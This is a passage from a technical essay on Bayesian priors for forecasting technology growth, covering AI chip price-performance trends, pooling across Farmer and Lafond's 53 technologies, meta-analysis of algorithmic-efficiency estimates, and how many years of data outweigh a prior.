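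Epoch AI's newer series also uses a different unit of performance, Total Processing Performance, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. This puts chips that calculate in 32, 16 or 8 bits on one scale. 32-bit speed misses much of the recent progress in AI chips, because designers have concentrated on lower-precision formats and on tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices. *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that chips are on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warned that its 32-bit price-performance figures were biased against specialised AI chips for this reason.

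Del Sozzo and colleagues show how much the unit can change the growth rate. For the same 68 chips, performance per dollar grew 31% per year in 32-bit arithmetic and 41% in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit rate rises to 50%, or 0.58 doublings per year, if it includes the speed-up that newer chips offer when at least half of the numbers are zero. That rate happens to match Epoch AI's for 2023 to 2025, although Del Sozzo and colleagues measured theirs over 18 years.

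These higher rates include gains that manufacturers can't repeat forever. Nvidia's datacenter chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those chips' 32-bit speeds, and the 16-bit trend includes the one-off gain from the switch. Multiplying speed by the number of bits removes only some of this effect. Nvidia's B300 chip, for example, performs about 3.1 times as many operations per second in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so its Total Processing Performance is about 1.6 times as high when rated at 4 bits, and US export rules use the highest rating.

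Estimates also disagree because they handle prices differently. Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its top chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their 102 chips because they lacked reliable prices. They also did not adjust prices for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's fit for 2023 to 2025 would fall from 49% to 45% per year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses purchase prices in 2024 dollars and leaves out electricity and cooling. In a comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI instead divides the cost of a complete eight-GPU server by eight.

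Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison further back in the newer unit. In 2025 dollars, they make Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. On a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price is 1, the same data put the GB300 at 2.33 and the H100 of early 2023 at 0.80. The H100 of early 2023 was therefore about 13 times as cost-effective as the P100, which is 0.52 doublings per year over seven years. This is well above 0.41, and the seven years end where the new data begin. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap between the long-run rate and the recent one comes from the change of unit. With a prior mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the posterior doubling time is 1.8 years instead of 2.0.

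### One generation of chips

The rise in the newer series after mid-2024 came mostly from Nvidia's two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. In Epoch AI's table, they account for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 20% in the fourth, and 79% a year later. At launch, the GB200 offered about 1.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100. Growth in the average depends on both how much better the new chip is and how fast buyers switch to it. Once they have all switched, the average stops rising until a better chip goes on sale.

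Twelve quarters with one such switch contain less information than 12 independent measurements. The quarterly averages from Epoch AI's table lie above a fitted line in the early quarters, below it in the middle ones and mostly above it again in the late ones. The errors in consecutive quarters have a correlation, r, of about 0.65. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is a little over 2 here. Twelve points give only a rough estimate of r, but doubling the standard error to 0.17 is reasonable. With the 0.10 prior, that raises the posterior doubling time from 2.0 to 2.2 years. Treating the shocks as permanent, as in a random walk, would further reduce the weight given to the data.

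The prices in the series also make the steps sharper. Epoch AI lowered the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but kept each other chip at a single price, so the series leaves out later discounts on older chips, which would have raised performance per dollar between generations.

### A variance term for the mismatch

A forecaster who wants the long-run rate g for GPUs in general can include the difference between the series in the model. Let the fitted slope be

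b = g + d + e

where e is the ordinary error in the slope, with standard deviation s, and d is the difference between growth in the newer series and growth in the quantity the prior describes. If d averages zero, has standard deviation m and is independent of e, the variances add, and the precision of the data falls from 1/s² to

1 / (s² + m²)

With s = 0.087 and m = 0.10, the precision falls from 1/s² = 132 to 1/(s² + m²) = 57. The table gives the posterior doubling time in years for three values of m.

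| Mismatch (m) | Prior 0.02 | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.41 | 1.99 | 1.82 |
| 0.10 | 2.44 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| 0.20 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 2.07 |

Judging by the differences between published estimates, 0.10 seems a reasonable value for m and 0.20 a cautious one. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit speed changes the growth rate in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data by 0.10 doublings per year, and counting the speed-up for zeros adds another 0.09. For 16-bit speed per dollar, they found 41% annual growth where Epoch AI had found 30%, a gap of 0.12 doublings per year. They attribute this gap to Epoch AI's more varied set of chips and its separate treatment of tensor cores.

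The mismatch term also limits how much we can learn from more data of the same kind. As the number of quarters grows, s shrinks towards zero, but m does not. With a prior standard deviation of 0.10 and m = 0.10, the new series gets at most half the weight, however long it runs.

The extra variance, m², can either widen the prior or weaken the data, depending on what the forecaster wants to predict. If the question is how much Total Processing Performance AI companies will get for their money, the newer series measures the right quantity and the older study does not, so m² should widen the prior. A prior standard deviation of 0.10 then becomes 0.14, and the posterior doubling time is 1.9 years, compared with 2.1 when m² weakens the data. If the question is about useful work, both series may measure the wrong quantity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports, in a November 2026 entry, that the world's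 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

If the direction of the mismatch is known, shifting the estimate is better than only widening it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a 2023 tool for forecasting transformative AI, does this for hardware. It starts from a projection of the speed of top GPUs and adds a separate rate for specialisation, such as lower-precision formats and better use of memory. The median rate is 0.1 orders of magnitude (0.33 doublings) per year, and the model stops adding it after a 250-fold gain. These values come from an internal poll at Epoch AI, so the method replaces one judgement with another, but readers can see and dispute the new one.

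The first half of the chip series shows how the mismatch term can reduce forecast error. A line fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly averages for the six quarters up to mid-2024 has a slope of about 0.10 doublings per year, with a standard error of only 0.05 because the series was smooth. A forecaster relying on those data alone would have expected performance per dollar to grow 1.1-fold in the next 18 months. Combining the data with the 0.10 prior gives 1.2-fold, and adding a mismatch term of 0.20 gives 1.4-fold. The tightest prior, with a standard deviation of 0.02, gives 1.5-fold without a mismatch term. Performance per dollar actually grew 2.4-fold, so all of these forecasts would have been too low, but those closest to the long-run rate would have missed by the least. No one could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because Epoch AI compiled the series later.

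## The case for pooling many technologies and estimates

Some technologies have no long-run growth rate on which to base a prior. A new kind of chip or training method may have only five years of noisy data, which is too little to estimate its growth rate well. Advocates of pooling argue that the forecaster should estimate the prior from the average and spread of growth rates among similar technologies. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, notes that this allows a more "objective" approach, because the analyst estimates the parameters of the prior from data instead of choosing them by judgement. Statisticians call models of this kind hierarchical and the result partial pooling.

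### The two-level model

Technology j has a true growth rate g_j. Its own data give a fitted rate b_j with standard error s_j. The true rates in turn come from a group distribution with mean M and standard deviation ω:

b_j ~ Normal(g_j, s_j²)

g_j ~ Normal(M, ω²)

If M and ω are known, this is the normal update again, with M as the prior mean and ω as the prior standard deviation. The weight on the group mean is called the shrinkage factor:

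B_j = s_j² / (s_j² + ω²)

estimate of g_j = B_j × M + (1 − B_j) × b_j

A technology with a long record and little noise has a small s_j, so its estimated growth rate stays close to the rate from its own data, while a short, noisy record moves the estimate most of the way to the group mean. Every technology gets the same rate if ω is zero, and each rate depends almost entirely on that technology's own data if ω is very large.

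The group has to supply M and ω. Each fitted rate differs from M for two reasons, the real difference between technologies and the error in the fit, so its variance around M is s_j² + ω². The best estimate of M is therefore an average of the fitted rates with weights 1/(s_j² + ω²), and when the members are about equally precise a plain average will do. For the spread, the simplest method takes the variance of the fitted rates and subtracts the average of the s_j²:

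ω² ≈ variance of the b_j − average of the s_j²

If the result is negative, the analyst sets ω to zero. A technology from outside the group needs a prior slightly wider than ω, because the estimate of M also has error.

### A prior from 53 technologies

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond list the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost and the standard deviation of the yearly changes (the noise). They pooled the forecast errors of the 53 technologies but used a separate growth rate for each, and did not shrink the rates. The last column below is 0.693 divided by the improvement (the yearly fall in that logarithm), which gives the number of years it takes for the amount a dollar buys to double.

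| Technology | Years of data | Improvement per year | Yearly noise | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 5.8 |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 8.7 |
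| Primary aluminium | 40 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 35 |

Only the technologies in the first five rows improve by more than 0.12 a year. Of the other 48, carbon black improves by 0.01 a year and the rest by between 0.02 and 0.12.

Suppose a new technology has five yearly changes on record, with an average improvement of 0.30 and yearly noise of 0.3. The average's standard error is 0.3/√5 = 0.134, and the technology's own data imply a doubling time of 2.3 years. Shrinking this estimate towards the four technologies that Farmer and Lafond class as hardware (disk drives, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes) requires a standard error for each of the four, which is its noise divided by the square root of its number of yearly changes.

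- Group mean: 0.473
- Variance of the four rates: 0.0085
- Average squared standard error: 0.0045
- Group variance ω²: 0.0085 − 0.0045 = 0.0040, so ω is 0.063
- Error variance of the group mean: 0.0085/4 = 0.0021
- Prior variance for a fifth member: 0.0040 + 0.0021 = 0.0061
- Shrinkage factor: 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0061) = 0.75
- Posterior mean: 0.75 × 0.473 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.43

The new technology now doubles every 1.6 years. The next table repeats the steps for other groups from the same source.

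| Group | Members | Mean | Prior standard deviation | Weight on the five years | Posterior mean | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 4 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 25% | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| All improving technologies | 53 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 55% | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| All technologies, improving or not | 66 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 52% | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| The 48 slower ones | 48 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.07 | 10 |

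The same five observations give a doubling time anywhere from 1.6 to 10 years, depending on which group of technologies they are pooled with. The choice of group is subjective, although the estimate of ω is objective once the group is fixed.

### Four series say little about the spread

The hardware calculation also depends on ω, which cannot be estimated precisely from four series because it is the difference between two small, uncertain numbers. If all four technologies had the same true rate, their fitted rates would still differ by at least this much more than a fifth of the time. Both 0 and 0.2 are therefore possible values for ω.

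A Bayesian analyst deals with this by giving ω a prior of its own and averaging over the values that the data leave open. With many members the choice of this prior hardly matters. With few it can decide the result, and Gelman works through the common candidates:

- A flat prior on the logarithm of ω looks natural for a quantity that must be positive, but it fails. The likelihood stays above zero as ω approaches zero, so the data can never rule out a spread of nothing, and an infinite amount of prior probability sits there.
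- An inverse-gamma prior on ω² with both parameters close to zero was a common default, because it keeps the algebra conjugate. When small values of ω are possible, the result depends heavily on how close to zero the analyst sets the parameters.
- A flat prior on ω itself needs at least three members. With four or five it allows very large spreads, so the estimates shrink too little.
- A half-t prior, which is the positive half of a Student t distribution centred on zero, declines slowly at large values. Gelman recommends this family when the group is small. The half-Cauchy is the member of it with one degree of freedom.

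Gelman's example is a set of trials of SAT coaching in eight schools. Under the flat prior, the data support values of the spread between schools up to about 20 points, with a thin tail beyond. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters at 1 lowers the estimated spread, which shrinks all eight schools' estimates more. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), instead states a preference for a half-normal prior with a scale of 1.

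That scale suits quantities that typically vary by about one unit. Growth rates in natural logarithms vary by about 0.1. A half-normal with a scale of 1 would be almost flat over that range, so the forecaster has to rescale it. The table gives the posterior for ω from the four hardware series under three priors, calculated numerically with a flat prior on the group mean.

| Prior on ω | Posterior median of ω | 95% chance that ω is below |
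|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

For the invented technology, the doubling time is about 1.55 years if ω is 0.05, 1.9 years if it is 0.15, and 2.2 years if it is 0.38. The last figure is almost the same as the estimate from the five years of data alone. The prior on ω therefore matters, but in this case much less than the choice of group. A scale of 0.1 reflects a judgement that growth rates within a family of related technologies rarely differ by more than about 0.2 a year. Someone who finds this too tight can double it.

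### Which group, and what shape

Pooling is sound when the forecaster knows nothing that would distinguish the new technology from the rest of the group before seeing its data. The full list of 53 technologies rarely meets that condition. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly by availability, and 39 of them are chemicals. They explain that the chemical data stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A prior built from the whole list is therefore largely a prior for the post-war chemical industry, and a forecaster who knows that the new product is a chip can already distinguish it from most of the list.

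A series' noise also helps predict its rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that noise is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. The invented series has noise of 0.3, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of 0.37 on that line. The four hardware series have noise between 0.24 and 0.38, while phthalic anhydride, among the noisiest of the chemicals, has 0.15. So even a forecaster who did not know what the product was would have reason to group it with the hardware. The two-level model above ignores this because it assumes that s_j carries no information about g_j.

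The normal distribution is also the wrong shape for the whole list. With a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15, it implies that about a quarter of technologies get more expensive, and it puts DNA sequencing almost five standard deviations above the mean. Most of the actual rates are close together, and a few are far higher. A log-normal prior fitted to the same 53 rates, which allows only positive rates and has a long upper tail, gives the invented technology a doubling time of 4.7 years instead of 3.2. If the forecaster instead uses two normal distributions, one for the five fast technologies and one for the 48 slower ones, and considers only the series' average rate, the chance that it belongs to the fast group is only about one in seven. These calculations start from the fact that 48 of the 53 technologies are slow, a proportion that depends more on who kept cost records than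 on anything about chips.

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because a one-sided test at the 10% level could not distinguish their improvement from zero. The removed series include crude oil, maize, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 0.13 a year. On average, the costs of the 13 barely changed. Excluding them made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but it makes the remaining 53 a biased prior for a product whose improvement is still in doubt. Putting the 13 back lengthens the doubling time of the invented technology only from 3.2 to 3.5 years, because its own data already point to fast improvement. They would matter more for a series with a fitted rate of 0.05. Technologies abandoned early seldom leave a cost record, which probably creates a larger bias that no one can correct from this table.

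The hardware group's mean growth rate of 0.47 in natural logarithms is 0.68 doublings per year, faster than the 0.41 (0.28 in natural logarithms) that Epoch AI found for GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The GPU rate is lower than that of any of the four hardware technologies in the group. Updating the hardware prior with the 2023 to 2025 chip trend gives a doubling time of 1.6 years, while a prior based on the GPU record, with a standard deviation of 0.10, gives 2.0 years. Pooling is for technologies that lack a long record of their own. For AI chips, the GPU record seems the better guide because it covers the same product for 15 years, while Farmer and Lafond's data end before the current generation of AI chips existed.

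### Four estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The same model can combine several studies of one growth rate, with studies taking the place of technologies. Medical statisticians call this a random-effects meta-analysis. Algorithmic efficiency is a good candidate because researchers have measured it several times and no single measurement is precise. It improves when a new method reaches the same performance with less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that it improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 per year, based on a 2024 study.

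Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained openly available image classifiers and counted the training operations each needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, allowing five guesses per image. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. They gave no uncertainty interval for this rate. The result also depends on training details, since making the learning rate decline more smoothly often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

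Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a doubling time of about 9 months on the same ImageNet data, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Without retraining any models, they fitted an equation to the published accuracy, compute and training data of more than a hundred models. In the equation, each passing year acts like extra compute or data, and the doubling time is how long this effect takes to equal a doubling of actual compute. The data could not determine all the coefficients, so they added normal priors centred on zero. Without these priors, about 5% of bootstrap rounds gave unrealistic values. The published interval is therefore already a kind of posterior, and a careful forecaster would not treat it as pure data.

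Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) adapted this approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training text, and let the effective size and effective data grow exponentially with time. Their preferred version, fitted to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. They tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models gives 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

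The newest estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines results on 38 benchmarks into one score for general capability. The researchers measured how the score rises with compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe. They credited algorithms with the frontier progress that extra compute could not explain. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell about 6-fold per year, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from measuring the effect of compute within families, which have only four models each. Two of the families imply yearly gains of 4-fold and 5-fold, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. The researchers distrusted the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

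The table gives the estimates in doublings per year so that they can be combined, with standard errors calculated from the 95% intervals. These standard errors are rough because two of the intervals are lopsided on this scale and the range of 1 to 50 covers three separate intervals.

| Study | Measured on | Doubling time (months) | Doublings per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification | 16 | 0.75 | not published |
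| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 9.0 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 8.4 | 1.43 | 0.47 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 4.6 | 2.58 | 1.44 |

### The random-effects combination

For the three studies with intervals, the estimates differ by less than their errors would lead one to expect, so the estimated ω is zero. The weights are then simply 1/s², and the combined rate is

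(1.34/0.74² + 1.43/0.47² + 2.58/1.44²) / (1/0.74² + 1/0.47² + 1/1.44²) = 1.49

doublings per year, with a standard error of 0.38. That is a doubling every 8.1 months, or growth of 2.8 times per year. The 2024 study gets two-thirds of the weight. An ω of zero here doesn't mean that the studies agree, only that the errors are large enough to hide any disagreement.

The 16-month figure is worth including even though it has no interval, because it is the most direct of the four measurements. The forecaster has to supply a standard error. A two- to fourfold change in measured efficiency over seven years is 0.14 to 0.29 doublings per year, so 0.2 is a reasonable guess for the measurement error. A standard error of 0.5 might be better, to allow for the figure's narrow scope.

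| Combination | Estimated ω | Doublings per year | Doubling time in months (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three studies with intervals | 0 | 1.49 | 8.1 (5.7 to 14) |
| Same, with the wider 2024 interval | 0 | 1.60 | 7.5 (4.6 to 21) |
| All four, standard error of 0.5 for the 2020 study | 0 | 1.22 | 9.9 (7.0 to 17) |
| All four, standard error of 0.2 for the 2020 study | 0.22 | 1.01 | 11.9 (8.5 to 20) |

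The central estimate varies from about 7 to 12 months, mainly because of an error the forecaster had to guess. For algorithmic efficiency, a prior with a mean of 1.3 doublings per year and a standard deviation of 0.5 would cover most of these results, and a much tighter prior would be hard to defend.

The intervals in the table are still too narrow because they assume independent errors. Besiroglu and Erdil worked on both the 2022 and 2024 studies, Anson Ho led both papers on language models, and the 2024 method is adapted from the 2022 one. Three of the four estimates also rely on statistically separating the effect of algorithms from that of compute. Since models became bigger and better designed at the same time, an error in that separation would probably bias all three in the same direction. If three equally precise estimates have errors correlated at 0.5, their combined standard error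 is 0.82 times that of a single study, compared with 0.58 times if the errors are independent.

### Whether the studies measure the same thing

Random-effects models allow the true rate to differ between studies, but they assume that the average of those rates is meaningful. Erdil and Besiroglu's results give a reason to doubt that. Their fitted equation implies that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every 0.7 months, because older methods could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of compute. They think that Hernandez and Brown got a slower rate partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of the later model ResNet-50, and found almost the same efficiency doubling time, 17 months. But for machine translation they found a 61-fold efficiency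 gain in three years, a doubling every 6 months.

The studies also differ in what they count as an algorithm. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. The 2025 study uses benchmark scores, which also reflect later improvements such as fine-tuning. Neither study can separate better algorithms from better training data.

The most serious challenge comes from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study by changing one component of a small language model at a time. The components they tested gave less than 10-fold in total. Together they produced a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold product of their separate gains. Adding innovations from the literature brings the total to less than 100-fold. Over 2012 to 2023,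 that is at most 0.6 doublings per year, or a doubling time of at least 20 months, which is well outside the 2024 study's interval.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to scale. Transformers, the design behind current language models, were 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, the advantage is about 77-fold. At 2023 levels, all the innovations together account for a 3,360-fold gain, and 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms, comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The 2017 and 2023 figures are long extrapolations, because the models the researchers trained had at most 29 million parameters. But if the explanation is even partly right, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on the developer's compute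 and on the older model chosen for comparison, so there is no single g for the four studies to estimate.

This affects forecasts that add the growth of algorithmic efficiency to the growth of compute. Most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency may have come from running a few good ideas at increasing scale. In that case, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should also lower the rate for algorithms, and draw both rates from a joint prior with positive correlation.

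## How many years of data outweigh a prior

New data outweigh a prior when they get more than half of the weight in the posterior mean. A more cautious forecaster might wait until the data get 90%. How long this takes depends on the width of the prior, the size of the noise in the data, and whether the noise is temporary or permanent. With one plausible set of numbers, the data reach 90% after about six years if the noise is temporary and after 81 years if it is permanent. All the calculations below assume that the technology's growth rate stays constant.

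### A prior measured in years

Suppose that each year of data gives one independent measurement of the growth rate g, with variance K². The average of T such measurements has variance K²/T. A prior with standard deviation s₀ is then as precise as

T₀ = K² / s₀²

years of data. T₀ is the prior's equivalent years, and the weight on the data in the posterior mean is

T / (T + T₀)

The data get 50% of the weight when T equals T₀ and 90% when T is nine times T₀. If K is 0.3 doublings per year and s₀ is 0.1, the prior carries as much weight as 9 years of data.

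Statisticians call the same quantity, counted in observations, the prior's effective sample size. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) gives the standard case, in which the data are normal with known variance s² and a prior with variance s²/n₀ carries as much information as n₀ observations.

It is harder to count how many observations a prior is worth when it covers several linked quantities, such as a joint prior on the growth of compute and of algorithmic efficiency. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) studies priors on networks of related variables. The updating formula for these priors suggests a number of equivalent observations, but a prior's real worth can differ from that number because information about one quantity also informs the others.

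T₀ measures how much information a prior contains, not how much the prior changes the answer. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (2020) distinguishes the two and finds that a prior's effect can vary greatly from one dataset to another. A prior worth 9 years of data narrows the interval but does not move the estimate if it is centred on the fitted slope. If the same prior is centred far from the slope, it moves the estimate a long way.

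### Temporary noise

In the simplest noise model, called trend-stationary, the logarithm of the quantity is a fixed straight line over time plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ at each observation. A high reading this quarter has no effect on the next one.

The variance of a fitted slope is the square of its standard error, σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². With f evenly spaced observations a year over T years, there are fT dates. For dates spread evenly over T years, the average squared distance from the midpoint is about T²/12. The sum is therefore about fT × T²/12 = fT³/12, and

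variance of the slope ≈ 12σ² / (fT³)

The variance falls with the cube of T. A longer record has more points, which accounts for one factor of T, and its points lie further from the middle, which accounts for the other two.

The data match the prior when this variance equals s₀². Solving for T gives

T₀ = (12σ² / (f s₀²))^(1/3)

With σ = 0.3, s₀ = 0.1 and quarterly data, T₀³ = 12 × 0.09 / (4 × 0.01) = 27, so the prior carries as much weight as T₀ = 3 years of data. The weight on the data is T³/(T³ + T₀³), which reaches 90% at 2.08 times T₀, or 6.2 years. T₀ falls only with the cube root of the observation frequency, from 4.8 years with yearly data to 2.1 years with monthly data.

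Temporary noise can also last for more than one observation, as when a shortage keeps chip prices high for several quarters. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out the effect for atmospheric measurements such as ozone levels. If neighbouring observations have a correlation of φ, the number of years needed to detect a trend rises by a factor of roughly

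[(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)]^(1/3)

To detect a trend of 5% per decade in monthly data with noise of 10%, a researcher needs 16.3 years if the months are independent and 23.4 years if the correlation between successive months, φ, is 0.5. Correlation increases the time needed to outweigh a prior by the same factor, so with φ = 0.5 the 3 years in the example become 4.3 and the 6.2 become 9. As φ approaches 1, shocks last so long that the noise behaves like a random walk, and the formula breaks down.

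### Permanent shocks

In a random walk with drift, each year's shock stays in the series for good:

y(t) = y(t−1) + g + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A technology that gets an unexpected boost this year continues from the new level.

The natural estimate of g is the average of the yearly changes. When the forecaster adds up the changes, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

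[(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_T − y_(T−1))] / T = (y_T − y₀) / T

Farmer and Lafond note in their derivation that the estimate depends only on the first and last points. It equals g plus the average of T independent shocks, so its variance is K²/T. In this case each year gives one independent measurement, and T₀ = K²/s₀² applies directly.

Quarterly data do not improve the estimate. If the yearly shock has variance K², each quarterly shock has variance K²/4, so the average of the 4T quarterly changes has variance K²/(16T). Multiplying that average by 4 to get a yearly rate multiplies its variance by 16, which gives K²/T, the same as with yearly data.

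More frequent data do help to estimate K. With n changes, the relative error in the estimated variance K² is about √(2/(n − 1)), or about 47% for ten years of yearly data and 13% for ten years of monthly data. A forecaster can therefore know quite precisely how noisy a technology's growth is and still know very little about its average rate.

Fitting a line by least squares to a random walk still gives an unbiased slope, with a variance about 20% higher than K²/T. The bigger problem is that the usual standard error formula assumes temporary noise, so the standard error it gives is far too small.

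The table gives the number of years needed for quarterly data to reach 50% and 90% of the weight when σ and K are both 0.3 doublings.

| Prior standard deviation | Temporary, 50% | Temporary, 90% | Permanent, 50% | Permanent, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.8 | 18 | 225 | 2,025 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 36 | 324 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1 | 9 |

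Halving the width of the prior quadruples the years of data needed to outweigh it when shocks are permanent, but adds only 59% when noise is temporary. With permanent shocks, no forecaster will collect enough data to outweigh a prior with a width of 0.02, so choosing one that tight effectively fixes the estimate.

### Evidence from 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then. For each technology and each possible year, they estimated the growth rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. To pool the errors across technologies, they divided each one by that technology's yearly noise.

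If shocks are permanent, the average squared error at a horizon of h years should grow in proportion to h + h²/5, and the errors did grow this way. If the shocks were temporary noise, only the noise in the first, last and forecast years would affect the error, because the forecast starts from the last observation and takes its slope from the first and last. The average squared error would then grow in proportion to 1 + h/5 + (h/5)². The two formulas give nearly equal values one year ahead, but at 20 years they give 100 and 21.

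The actual errors were larger than either prediction, and their squares were about twice what a random walk with independent shocks implies. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. The best match across all horizons was θ = 0.63. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gave only 0.25, but the series are so short that these individual estimates are unreliable.

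Carry-over makes a prior worth more years of data, because consecutive changes repeat some of the same information. The variance of the estimated growth rate rises by a factor of (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 for θ = 0.63 and 1.5 for θ = 0.25. With θ = 0.63, the 9 years in the example become 17 and the 81 become 154.

This is good evidence that technology costs don't return quickly to a fixed trend line, but weaker evidence that they never return, since a shock that fades over several decades would look permanent in a 20-year test. The sample is mostly chemicals and contains no AI chips.

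### Faster technologies are noisier

Converted to doublings per year, the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted between noise (K) and yearly improvement (g) is K ≈ 0.03 + 0.76g. It explains 87% of the variation in K between technologies. They knew of no reason to expect faster-improving technologies to be noisier, but suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

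The relation is useful because a short record gives a poor estimate of K. It also changes which priors are strong. The table gives the equivalent years of data, without carry-over, for two priors, one with a standard deviation of 0.10 doublings per year and one with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the growth rate.

| Growth rate (doublings per year) | K | Equivalent years, width 0.10 | Equivalent years, width a quarter of g |
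|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 62 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 240 | 10 |

Data easily outweigh a prior of fixed width for a slow technology but barely shift it for a fast one. A forecaster who uses a width of 0.10 for both chip prices and a quantity that doubles twice a year makes a much stronger claim about the second. Stating the width as a fraction of the rate is safer. For fast technologies, a prior accurate to within a quarter of the rate carries as much weight as about ten years of data, however fast they improve. Estimating a fast technology's growth rate to within 10% from its own record takes nearly 60 years of data. The last row extrapolates beyond the data, since the fastest technology on the list, DNA sequencing, improved by about 1.2 doublings per year.

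### Adding the prior to the forecast-error formula

Farmer and Lafond's error formula has two parts. Let h be the horizon in years (τ in their notation) and T the number of yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. Future shocks add up over the horizon and contribute hK² to the variance of the forecast. The error in the growth rate, with variance K²/T, gets multiplied by h and contributes h²K²/T. Together,

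variance of the forecast error = K² (h + h²/T)

A prior affects only the second part. The posterior variance of the growth rate is K²/(T + T₀), since precisions add, and so

variance of the forecast error = K² (h + h²/(T + T₀))

The prior lengthens the record by T₀ years. The table applies both formulas to a technology with K = 0.3, five yearly changes on record and a prior worth 9 years. It gives the standard deviation of the forecast error in doublings, and the last column shows the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly.

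| Horizon (years) | No prior | With prior | Growth rate known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
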